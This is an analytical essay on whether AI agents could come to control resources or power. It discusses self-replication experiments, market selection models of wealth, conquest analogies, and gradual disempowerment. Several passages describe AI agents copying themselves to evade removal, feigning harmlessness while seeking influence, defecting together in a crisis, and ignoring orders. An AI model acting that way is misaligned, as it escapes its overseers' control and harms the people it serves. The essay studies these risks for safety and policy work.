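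Tests of the whole process are more recent. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* describes an experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, in which some models copied themselves to another computer in a controlled network. The researchers had instructed the models to do this and had deliberately made the computers vulnerable. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who did not take part, thought the results could be much less alarming at a real company with even moderate monitoring. He also pointed out that large models' files are so big that moving them would attract attention.

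Smaller models would weaken his second objection. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said its experiments suggested small models might be months away from being able to replicate on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests that left out some security steps (Reuters, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

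Household devices would change two of the five requirements. A copy would not need an income, because the device's owner pays for the electricity. It might also last longer than in a data centre with professional staff, because few people check what their appliances are computing. But small models are usually less capable, and a copy on a slow device might do little except persist. It could resemble the stripped-down replicators in the digital experiments more than the capable agents that might take over an economy.

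These results are about copying, but a population's growth depends just as much on removal. An experiment that ends once a copy is running shows that a system can copy itself, but not how long the copy would last once people outside the experiment started looking for it. The institute's remark that models struggled to keep their access to computing is one of the few pieces of evidence on this question, and it dates from 2025.

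### Gates and thresholds

*Evolvable AI* proposes to interrupt the process at each stage. An AI system would need a person's approval to deploy or host itself. Developers would record where each modified version of a model came from and review it before others could build on it. Routine tests for deception would make deceptive systems less likely to survive. The Brighter Side also lists licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system.

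An approval requirement is easiest to enforce when a company runs the model on its own computers, since nobody else has the weights. Once a developer has published the weights, the requirement can still bind cloud companies and law-abiding users, but it can't stop somebody willing to break it. Controlling published models therefore depends more on how quickly defenders find and remove unauthorised copies.

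Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to *PNAS*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators to enforce. They want an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole agentic system, including the software around the model, for five properties:

- It can replicate or start new instances by itself.
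- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- It has ways to vary, such as rewriting or retraining itself.
- Something selects among the versions, whether a benchmark, a market or the need to evade removal.
- It has access to an outside environment, for example through a browser or cloud services.

They cite Continual Harness, a recent project in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run, as a sign of urgency. They would require developers of high-impact agents to record which earlier versions each prompt, memory, tool and model came from. An agent would also have to meet fixed conditions before release. These include that it must not obtain cloud computing without human involvement or deploy itself unsupervised, that the developer must be able to revoke versions of it, and that shutdown tests must be specified in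 advance.

Many ordinary products already have several of the five properties. A customer service agent that keeps a memory, updates its instructions, uses a browser and stays in service only if it performs well has four of them. An assessment that flagged any system with three properties would cover a large part of the market, while one that required all five would apply mainly to systems that can start copies of themselves. Rana and Singh's letter lists properties that could form a measurable threshold, but it does not say how many of them, or how much of each, should trigger controls.

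The assessment also leaves out whether a system could pay for its copies and how long the copies would last. Both factors determine whether a system that can evolve would spread. Regulators could measure part of this without building a dangerous system. For instance, inspectors could plant harmless programs that use computing power without permission and time how long cloud companies take to find them.

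## Whether better decision-makers end up with the wealth

An escaped agent would need its own income to pay for computing, while an agent in ordinary use earns money for somebody else. Whether agents that do more of the work also gain more money and computing power therefore depends on who keeps the earnings. Economists have studied a simpler case, in which traders keep what they earn, and asked whether those who make good decisions come to own the market if they start with a small share of its wealth.

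### The market selection hypothesis

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profits, although managers often lack the information to do so. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, however they reason. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins by quoting him: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. Milton Friedman added in 1953 that a firm that happens to act like a profit maximiser will gain resources to expand, while other firms will lose resources and need outside money to survive.

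Paul Cootner applied the same idea to investors in 1964. Those who forecast better than average should accumulate wealth, and their forecasts should then have more influence on the market price. Lawrence Blume and David Easley later coined the term "market selection hypothesis" for the claim that markets move resources toward rational decision-makers, as they recall in a survey, *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008).

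### A bet on a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Before each toss, Ada puts 60% of her money on heads and 40% on tails, while Ben puts half of his on each. All the money goes into one pot, which the winning bets share in proportion to their size. After heads, the ratio of Ada's wealth to Ben's has grown by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. After tails, it has shrunk by a factor of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

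0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.020

If Ada starts with 1% of the money, the ratio of her money to the rest has to rise from 1/99 to 1 before she owns half. Since ln 99 is about 4.6, this takes about 228 tosses. This is the constant-advantage model again, with an s of about 2% and wealth in place of numbers. Luck still matters a good deal. There is about a 6% chance that Ada has less than 1% of the money after 228 tosses.

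The odds change as Ada gets richer. At first they are close to even, because Ben has nearly all the money. When Ada owns half, the pot pays out as if heads had a 55% chance, and the figure approaches 60% as her share approaches 100%. Blume and Easley show that the market's implied probability is always the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. After each toss, it changes exactly as a single careful statistician would update their beliefs.

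Only strategies already in the market can win. If the best bettor in the market splits her money 55/45 and the true probabilities are different, she still ends up with all the money, and the market odds stay wrong permanently.

Ada also stops gaining if Ben copies her. If he switches to 60/40 after 50 tosses, her share typically stays at about 2.7%. Blume and Easley leave imitation out of their models, partly because people in financial markets may trade much faster than they learn from each other. They expect learning to matter more in a slow market, such as housing in a small town. The market for AI agents is probably more like the slow one, since a firm may need years to take its rivals' customers, while the rivals can buy a similar agent within months.

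### Saving counts as much as accuracy

So far nobody has spent anything. Let β be the fraction of wealth that a bettor carries into the next round, q the true probability of heads, and b the fraction of her bets that she places on heads. Her error, I, is

I = q ln(q/b) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − b))

This is zero for Ada and 0.020 for Ben. Blume and Easley define a trader's survival index as

survival index = ln β − I

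The trader with the highest index ends up with all the wealth. (In their model β is strictly a discount factor, which measures how much a trader values the future, but in a simple version it equals the fraction saved.)

If Ada spends 3% of her wealth each round and Ben spends nothing, her index is ln 0.97, or about −0.030, and his is −0.020, so she loses ground even though she bets perfectly. If they start with equal wealth, she typically holds only 1% of the total after about 445 rounds. She must spend less than 2% a round to stay ahead of him.

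Paying for forecasts reduces an agent's wealth just as other spending does. If Ada has to pay $1 per toss for her forecast, she gains on Ben only while she has more than about $50, because below that the dollar is over 2% of her wealth. An accurate agent that uses a lot of computing could therefore fail only because it starts with too little wealth. Blume and Easley's 2007 article mentions a model by Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders never disappear.

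Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually own everything. Sandroni (2000) notes in summarising that work that if nobody follows this rule, the richest traders need not be the best forecasters. His paper, *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, then shows that if some of a group of equally patient traders have correct expectations, only those traders survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this to a wide class of economies with complete markets, in which people can bet on every possible outcome separately. In these economies, survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on how much a trader dislikes risk.

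Ada knows the coin's bias, but an AI agent would usually have to learn it from the tosses. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two ways of learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of possible biases and gives more weight to those that fit the results. A no-regret learner needs no such list and adjusts its bets to do nearly as well as the best fixed split would have done in hindsight. A trader's regret is how far it falls short of that split, and it survives only if its regret never exceeds any rival's by more than some fixed amount. A good no-regret learner's regret grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the number of tosses. But the regret of a Bayesian whose list includes the true bias soon stops growing, so the no-regret learner eventually loses everything to it.

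Small errors can remove the Bayesian's advantage. If its list contains only 50% and 58%, it settles on 58% and loses about 0.0008 per toss compared with someone who bets 60/40. The Bayesian may well be richer than a no-regret learner for the first few thousand tosses, but it then falls behind permanently. Easley and colleagues found that small random errors in updating have the same effect. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of the world could therefore gain wealth for a long time before it began to lose it.

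### High returns and lucky gamblers

A trader can earn a higher average return than Ada and still go broke. Suppose Cal, who is overconfident, splits his money 75/25 between heads and tails, and Dot bets everything on heads. Both have too little money to move the odds from even.

| Bettor | Split | Average gain per toss | Average change in log wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 50/50 | 0% | 0 |
| Ada | 60/40 | 4% | +0.020 |
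| Cal | 75/25 | 10% | −0.034 |
| Dot | 100/0 | 20% | Loses everything at the first tails |

Cal's average gain is more than twice Ada's because a few very lucky sequences would make him enormously rich, but in a typical sequence he loses about 3% per toss. An AI agent that maximised expected profit regardless of risk would bet like Dot.

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) argues that traders like Cal can nevertheless come to dominate as a group. Noise traders act on mistaken beliefs. Those in the paper's model underestimate how much returns vary, so they take too much risk and earn higher expected returns. The probability that they eventually hold a large share of all wealth in the model is close to one, even though they consume more than rational investors.

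For example, if a thousand Cals each bet on a separate coin at fixed even odds, most of them get poorer. But the group's total wealth grows by close to 10% per toss for the first few dozen tosses, because the few winners are so rich.

Blume and Easley reject De Long and colleagues' argument for two reasons. First, De Long and colleagues assumed that noise traders do not affect prices. If such traders owned most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes and others could profit from betting against them. Second, De Long and colleagues treated the number of traders as infinite before considering the long run. With any finite number, each noise trader's share of wealth eventually falls toward zero, and so does the group's total share.

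This is right about the long run, but the long run could be much longer than an AI agent's working life. Thousands of copies of an overconfident agent might make a few dozen large decisions each before their developer replaced them, and their total wealth could rise the whole time. If owners then copied the agents that had earned the most, they would be copying those that had taken big risks and been lucky. A rising share of wealth under agents' management would therefore be weak evidence that agents decide well, unless it lasted through some bad years.

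### Other ways accurate traders lose

Real markets are incomplete, and that alone can reverse the result. In an example from Blume and Easley, two traders can save only by buying one asset. The realist correctly expects it to double his money each period, while the optimist wrongly expects it to triple hers, so she saves more. They have equal wealth at date 1, but by date 10 the realist has only 2.5% of the total. He knows she is wrong, but no trade lets him profit from her mistake. In a more complicated version with two possible outcomes, adding an asset that pays out in only one of them lets him bet against her, and her share of the wealth shrinks toward zero instead.

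Much of what a good decision-maker knows is not something it can bet on in a market. For example, an agent might see that a private company's plan will fail, but nobody sells a contract that pays out if it does.

Short lives also protect the wealth of people with inaccurate beliefs. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market in which people die and new ones enter. Prices depend on rich people who were right in the past, and those with better beliefs about the present tend to die before they have time to profit. Ada would need 228 tosses to own half the market. If she were an AI system and her developer retired her after 100, she would typically own about 7%, and her successor could build on her gains only by inheriting them.

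The result also depends on traders' preferences. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) found that it holds if either total income in the economy or relative risk aversion stays within fixed limits, but not much more generally. In standard models, a single number determines both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift spending from one year to another. Recursive preferences separate the two (QuantEcon, *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*). Borovička (2020) showed that, with such preferences, less accurate traders can survive or even dominate for broad ranges of plausible parameter values (*Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*).

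A minority faces a further problem if outcomes depend on what people with money expect, as inflation partly does. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) describes two traders, one who gives state 0 a 60% chance each period and one who gives state 1 a 60% chance. The true chance is 60% for whichever state the market as a whole considers more likely, so the richer trader is right because he is richer. If one trader started with 1% of the wealth, the log of his wealth relative to the other's would fall by about 0.081 per period on average, four times as fast as Ben loses to Ada. He could overtake the other trader only through a long run of luck. Like the growth models, this model has a threshold, here at half of the wealth.

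Wealth is also an imperfect measure of influence over prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2006) showed that irrational traders can affect prices significantly even after their share of wealth has become negligible.

### Who keeps an agent's earnings

Ada and Ben keep what they win, but an AI system's earnings would probably go to its owner. Grace thinks this matters because people get most of their power from knowledge and goods that others have built up, and they get access to these mainly by selling their work. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace expects that an AI system somewhat more capable than a person would also do better to take part in the economy than to build up a private stock of technology. Wages would then be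 its main route to power, and it would lose that route if its owner collected the money. However, she notes that an agent that writes advertisements for its owner might be able to word them so that they also slightly serve its own goals.

An agent that hands over everything it earns has β = 0. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so is the agent's survival index, however accurate the agent is. Suppose Ada is an AI agent owned by a woman called Olga. After about 228 tosses, Olga typically owns half the market and Ada still owns nothing. Agents that decide well would then make their owners richer than other people, at least until those people bought equally good agents or used tools that recommended betting 60/40.

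This is a serious gap in the argument that a small share of agents grows into control, because under current arrangements agents would not gain wealth from their work even if they were better than everyone else at everything. Those arrangements can change, though, and Grace herself accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run as they become more capable.

### Agents with money of their own

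An agent could gain a positive β if it held funds that nobody regularly took away. The agents in the OpenLife experiment began to earn an income from outside, but an agent would also have to keep the money and decide how to invest it.

Even then, an agent's wealth might grow slowly. Suppose an agent owns 1% of a fund and a person owns the other 99%. The person spends 3% of her wealth each year and the agent spends nothing. If their investments grew equally, the agent would need about 151 years to own half. If it had to spend 2% a year on computing, it would need about 450 years. If it spent nothing and its investments grew 5% more each year than hers, it would need 58 years. An agent that never retires and has few expenses could become rich by saving, even if it were no better than people at investing, but people would have plenty of time to notice.

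They could also tax the agent's wealth, which would lower β in the same way as spending does. In the case that takes 58 years, an annual tax of about 7.6% would stop the agent's share from growing.

Legal personality would make it easier for an agent to hold funds, since the law would recognise it as an owner that can sign contracts and go to court. Grace notes that AI systems without the legal rights that people have would be at a disadvantage in trade. But legal personality would not be enough for an AI system to keep its earnings. Companies already have it, and their shareholders can still take the profits. A human shareholder in an AI system could do much the same. The important change would be for nobody to have the right to withdraw the system's money. An agent that held the only password to an account might also control the money without legally owning it, for as long as the account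 provider and the courts allowed this.

The third possibility, which requires no new law, is that an owner keeps legal title to a fund or company but lets an agent decide everything about it, including how much to reinvest and how much to pay her. The agent's resource share could then be very large if measured by who decides how to use the money, even though the agent would own nothing.

Competition might then favour agents that pay their owners little. In a 1999 model that Blume and Easley summarise, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed that firms which maximise the expected value of their dividends do not maximise their own chance of survival. Such a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, because its owners prefer to have the money. Eventually a series of losses exhausts the reserve and the firm fails. Firms that keep more have a chance of lasting indefinitely. If new firms differ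 enough in their policies, almost all the long-term survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits for their owners.

If agents set the dividends at thousands of companies, the same process could lead to an economy where companies keep most of their earnings, even if no agent wanted wealth for itself. A patient owner might approve, because her shares would be worth more each year. She could still order a larger dividend whenever she liked, as long as she had kept the power to overrule the agent and understood the business well enough to use that power.

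## How a share of work or wealth becomes control

A very small group can control far more than it produces. In 2018, the biologists Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that humans make up a tiny part of the Earth's biomass. Yet humans decide whether many other species survive. In a warehouse company with 1,000 workers and five directors, the directors do almost none of the work but can close the business.

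A company's workers have some control too, because they can strike, but this only shows when they disagree with the directors. To see how much control people and AI agents each have, we should likewise look at cases where their goals differ. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases a month and a manager cancels 20 of them. The agent makes 99.8% of the decisions, but the manager has nearly all the control if she could have cancelled any of the other purchases. She has much less if she didn't have time to check them.

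*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly describes human influence as the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. People could lose this influence while remaining numerous and prosperous. The loss is permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it, so depending on AI systems or temporarily delegating to them does not by itself make it permanent.

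### Conquest by a small force

In a 2020 post for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests to argue that a group can take over the world without starting with more power than everybody else combined or growing much faster than they do.

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, over 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlán. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own came to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. An uprising then drove him out of the capital with heavy losses, but he returned with the Tlaxcalans and other local allies. By the final assault in May 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders.

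The Spaniards were therefore about 1% of their own side. Without allies, each of the original 500 would have had to match 160 warriors, even on the lowest estimate of the Aztec army. With 80,000 allies, they needed hardly any advantage in fighting, but they had to end up in charge of the alliance. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he arrived in Inca territory in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush, although an army of some 40,000 was nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*. The Spaniards then governed through puppet rulers, but it took them until 1572 to put down the rebellions and stop fighting each other. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers. By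 1513 he had carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, fighting several battles against enemies who had more cannons. He did not try to conquer the empires behind those ports, so his success is better evidence about controlling trade than about controlling countries.

Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment would have conquered Mexico. He guesses, while admitting that he is not a historian, that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had experience of such conquests and their opponents did not. Macmillan says that historians have emphasised a combination of causes, including the conquerors' boldness, their firepower and horses, and divisions within the empires. If the conquests needed all of these, they are poor evidence that cunning alone would be enough.

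The role of disease is also disputed. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of Tenochtitlán. In the comments on his post, Kokotajlo answered a similar claim by pointing out that smallpox arrived after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, that it struck Cortés's allies too, and that a huge army still defended the capital. He accepts that disease may have caused chaos the Spaniards could exploit. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic or a civil war.

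If AI agents could win in this way, their initial share of all AI systems would hardly matter. Ten agents among 1,000 systems might be enough, and agents would become common only after they had won. Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the advisers somehow ending up as the real rulers. This could happen only if people were divided, some of them accepted the agents' help, and those people could not later take back the power they had lent. The Aztecs and Incas also knew almost nothing about the Spanish, whereas developers can test an agent, limit its access or switch it off before it has any allies.

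### Influence through useful work

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how AI systems could gain control by first being useful. Training tries out many variants of a system and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing good work is a good way to get influence.

Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems. It might do so often, because influence helps with so many goals. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending.

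Early on, influence-seeking systems would make money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. If people gave more responsibility to the systems that looked harmless, they would reward that appearance, as in the earlier example of careful deceivers. Other AI systems could look for the influence-seekers, but they would succeed only while they could outthink them, and some of these monitors might be seeking influence too. Occasionally a system would fail openly, such as an automated company that took the money and disappeared. If people dealt well with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them adopt expensive precautions.

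Christiano expects the break to come once people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together, probably during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The break could be very abrupt. Suppose an agent expects to get 30% of what it wants if it keeps cooperating, all of it if it succeeds in seizing control, and nothing if it tries and fails. Cooperating is the better choice while its chance of success is below 30%, so it behaves equally well at 5% and at 29%. If a crisis then raises the chance from 25% to 35% for a thousand such agents, they might all stop cooperating in the same week without any agreement among them.

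Control could also change hands without a disaster. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders give an order and find that their largely automated forces ignore it. If they try to respond through other automated institutions, they may have the same problem there.

Christiano accepts that any precise version of such a story is highly unlikely. The general danger depends more on which positions agents hold than on how many there are, as with the earlier agent that decided which power stations run. People would be much safer if they could still run essential services without agents, but Christiano warns that keeping this ability might be very expensive.

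### When nobody needs people's work

People might also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this *Gradual Disempowerment* in a 2025 paper of that name. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they relied on human labour and thinking, and that this reason disappears as AI takes over both. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises how it would happen:

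- **The economy.** AI replaces workers, and people also lose their part in economic decisions.
- **Culture.** AI produces much of what people read and watch, and may exploit their psychological weaknesses. Until now, a culture that left its members unable to work would have struggled to survive. With AI doing the work, such a culture could last.
- **The state.** AI runs the administration effectively, but citizens have few ways to take part. A government that does not need their work has less reason to listen to them.

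Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. For example, people who no longer earn wages may have less money to campaign for a law that would protect them.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, presents a model of when being needed protects people. Before AI, people have all the resources. AI then makes whatever people keep s times as productive, so they need only a fraction 1/s of all resources to be as well off as before. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could achieve without people, and let m be the share of resources that keeps human labour and institutions going. If the AI does not care about people at all, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

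θ < 1 − (the larger of m and 1/s)

With s = 5 and m = 10%, people need 20% of all resources, and the deal is possible as long as the AI could achieve less than 80% of its output without them. The formula does not include the AI's capability, so an extremely capable AI that still depended on human-run chip factories would have a reason to share with people, while a much weaker AI that didn't need people would not.

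People could still have some leverage over a fully independent AI if they could do it enough damage. In the model, the damage has to exceed 1/s of what the AI could produce, which is 20% in the example. Being able to destroy 50 units of output would be enough when the AI produces 100 units, but not when it produces 1,000. Mohseni assumes that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable, but does not claim to prove it. The dependence could last if new tasks for people keep appearing.

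An agreement between AI systems and people could be peaceful and still leave people worse off than before AI. A farmer who gives a gang half his harvest to avoid losing all of it prefers the deal to a fight, but he would be better off if the gang did not exist.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes the economic part of their argument most strongly. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax anything above that. The people with most of the money would also decide most of what the culture industry sells. Heads of government and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose power, and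 there would be few enough of these leaders to reach an agreement. On this view, everybody losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

If that is right, most people could lose their influence without AI agents gaining it. This might happen even without agents, because tools that replaced most workers would also weaken those workers' bargaining position. Mohseni points out that the workers would then be bargaining with the people who control the tools.

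The weak point of the reply is that people can own something without controlling it. Several European monarchs still reign but no longer hold the power their ancestors had. Christiano describes investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The reply largely avoids this problem by assuming that AI is truthful and aligned. An AI system might also be loyal to an institution, such as a company or a ministry, that serves people less well than they think.

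Even the reply presents a version of the argument that is stronger than expected. In that version, people who let AI systems pursue worthless projects gain an advantage over their neighbours, and come to believe that this is fine. They choose AI systems that play down the long-term risks. Those who object start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. Nobody takes anything by force, and many people approve at every stage.

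Jedlička objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. In these scenarios, society moves toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people have often resisted technologies or changed how they used them. He expects movements for and against AI, differences between countries, and perhaps a major social conflict before the most powerful systems arrive, because people will act on what they expect.

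In Mohseni's terms, opposition works best while people still have leverage. A general strike could stop an economy if people did 60% of the work, but might go almost unnoticed if they did 2%. Votes, courts and control of the police could protect people for longer than their labour does, as long as officials carry out the decisions. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest early in the process, when people can also most easily regain what they have lost.

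### Head starts, rights and corporations

Grace doubts that a more intelligent party would necessarily overcome a rival with more money, allies or social standing. Elephants are more intelligent than gnats but have not defeated them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence, which is useful but far from control. Such comparisons would show little if people were too similar in ability, but Grace argues that human differences are fairly large, at least in chess. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while amateurs are perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above random play.

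She separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to have an even larger share later. The second is that the more intelligent party will gain the larger share even if its rival starts with more. She knows of no good reason to believe either. The first would favour people, who start with nearly all the control, so the argument that a minority of agents would win depends on the second.

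The total amount of thinking AI systems can do also matters. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the best scientists of the century. An agent somewhat more capable than a person should not be able to build better weapons by itself than such a project could. Grace thinks that AI systems with slightly more ability in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could.

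These objections are strong against a conquest by a few agents, because AI systems may begin without property, votes or anybody's trust. But Cortés also started with a tiny share of the region's power, and he became strong by finding allies. His case supports Grace's view that alliances matter, but it also shows that a large head start may not protect a divided empire. Agents that offered valuable advice could find allies too, and Grace sees a constant risk that persuasive AI systems would talk people into handing them power.

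A head start gives people less protection in Christiano's scenario, because the systems would gain trust and important positions through years of useful work. Denying them legal rights would slow this down, but an agent that runs a power grid for its owner doesn't need to own the grid to control it. In gradual disempowerment, there may be no contest for control. People would start with all the advantages and give them up one at a time. A head start would give them longer to notice, but they might still not stop in time.

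Grace's last objection is that the whole argument about AI seems to apply to corporations too. Corporations pursue goals, seek power and do things far beyond any individual's ability. Their goals differ from what is good for people, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future, yet most people think the problems they cause are manageable. Somebody might answer that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace accepts that such answers may work, but then anyone making the argument about AI has to rely on these differences and show that they are real.

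The human workforce is probably the most important of these differences. A company that plans something terrible needs employees to carry it out, and they can refuse, leak documents or testify. It also needs human customers. A company run by a few people with thousands of agents would lose most of the restraint that employees provide, and if it sold mainly to other automated companies, it would lose much of the restraint that customers provide. The comparison is therefore quite reassuring about an economy in which agents work under many human employees, but much less so about one in which agents have replaced those employees. It is also a poor guide to conquest, since few modern companies have armies. Christiano lists companies obsessed with growth among his examples of influence-seekers, and he expects influence-seekers to dominate only if neither competition nor deliberate suppression stops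 them.

### Whether agents would act together

A majority of agents acts as a single controller only if the agents want the same thing or can agree on a plan. Suppose important decisions require a majority of some kind of power, such as votes or weapons. Two rival groups of agents each hold 45%, and people hold 10%. Any two of the three form a majority, so people are as powerful as either group, even though agents hold 90% in total. If the two groups of agents unite, people have no power over these decisions.

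Agents loyal to different owners might stay divided for as long as the owners do. The owners would then still have control, although some might have much more than others. Agents with their own goals might also check each other, for instance by reporting a rival that was preparing to seize power.

They might also prefer to make a deal. Suppose each group has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. Each can expect to get 40% by fighting and 50% by sharing equally, so both gain from a deal if they trust each other to keep it. Trust would be hard to establish if one group was growing faster, because it could demand better terms later. A comment on Christiano's post suggests that AI systems, unlike people, could solve this by merging their goals and becoming copies of each other. A country that allowed its AI-run companies to merge could gain an economic advantage,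 but might end up with one AI controlling its whole economy.

Kokotajlo's cases give reason not to rely on AI systems being divided. The conquistadors still won, even though they fought each other during their conquests and Pizarro's men had a civil war. The people they defeated were divided too, and those who joined one side did not necessarily keep their independence. In the 45-45-10 example, people who helped one group defeat the other would face the winner alone. To stay safe, they would have to support whichever group was weaker and switch sides when that changed.

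Even agents with no common plan may fail together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity has no single seat of authority, and that its resilience has depended on having many parts that fail for different reasons. Suppose ten power companies use different agents, each of which fails in 1% of crises, independently of the others. The chance that all ten fail in the same crisis is one in a hundred billion billion. If the agents are all copies of one model and fail in the same situations, the chance is one in a hundred. Counting agents or owners can therefore overstate how divided the agents are, so the number of different models they run on also matters.

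Agents could still protect people from other agents if cheating brought no advantage. In Mohseni's model, when AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, the population stays aligned only while somebody reliably punishes misaligned variants. Other agents could do some of the punishing, alongside developers who retire bad systems and customers who stop using them. But these agents would need a reason to keep punishing, as the norm enforcers did in Chassang's farm economy.

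### One unit instead of two sides

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that humans and AI could instead become so dependent on each other that they form a single evolutionary unit. Selection would then favour some combinations of people and AI over others, and it would make less sense to ask which of the two had won.

If humans and AI systems merged into a single unit, one part could still control the other. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. As Mohseni notes, most of their genes moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which put the host in control. A merger might therefore keep humans in existence without giving them much say. Other partnerships between species have broken down when one partner stopped needing the other.

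Human–AI teams are a much looser combination that already exists. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with such teams before they compete directly with autonomous agents. Suppose a lawyer works with an AI system that drafts every contract, while she talks to the clients and signs the result. The team may win business from lawyers who work alone, which benefits her. But if her signature later becomes a formality that her law firm could get from anybody, the team can keep succeeding while she loses influence over its work. How much control she keeps depends on whether she can replace the AI system more easily than the firm can replace her.
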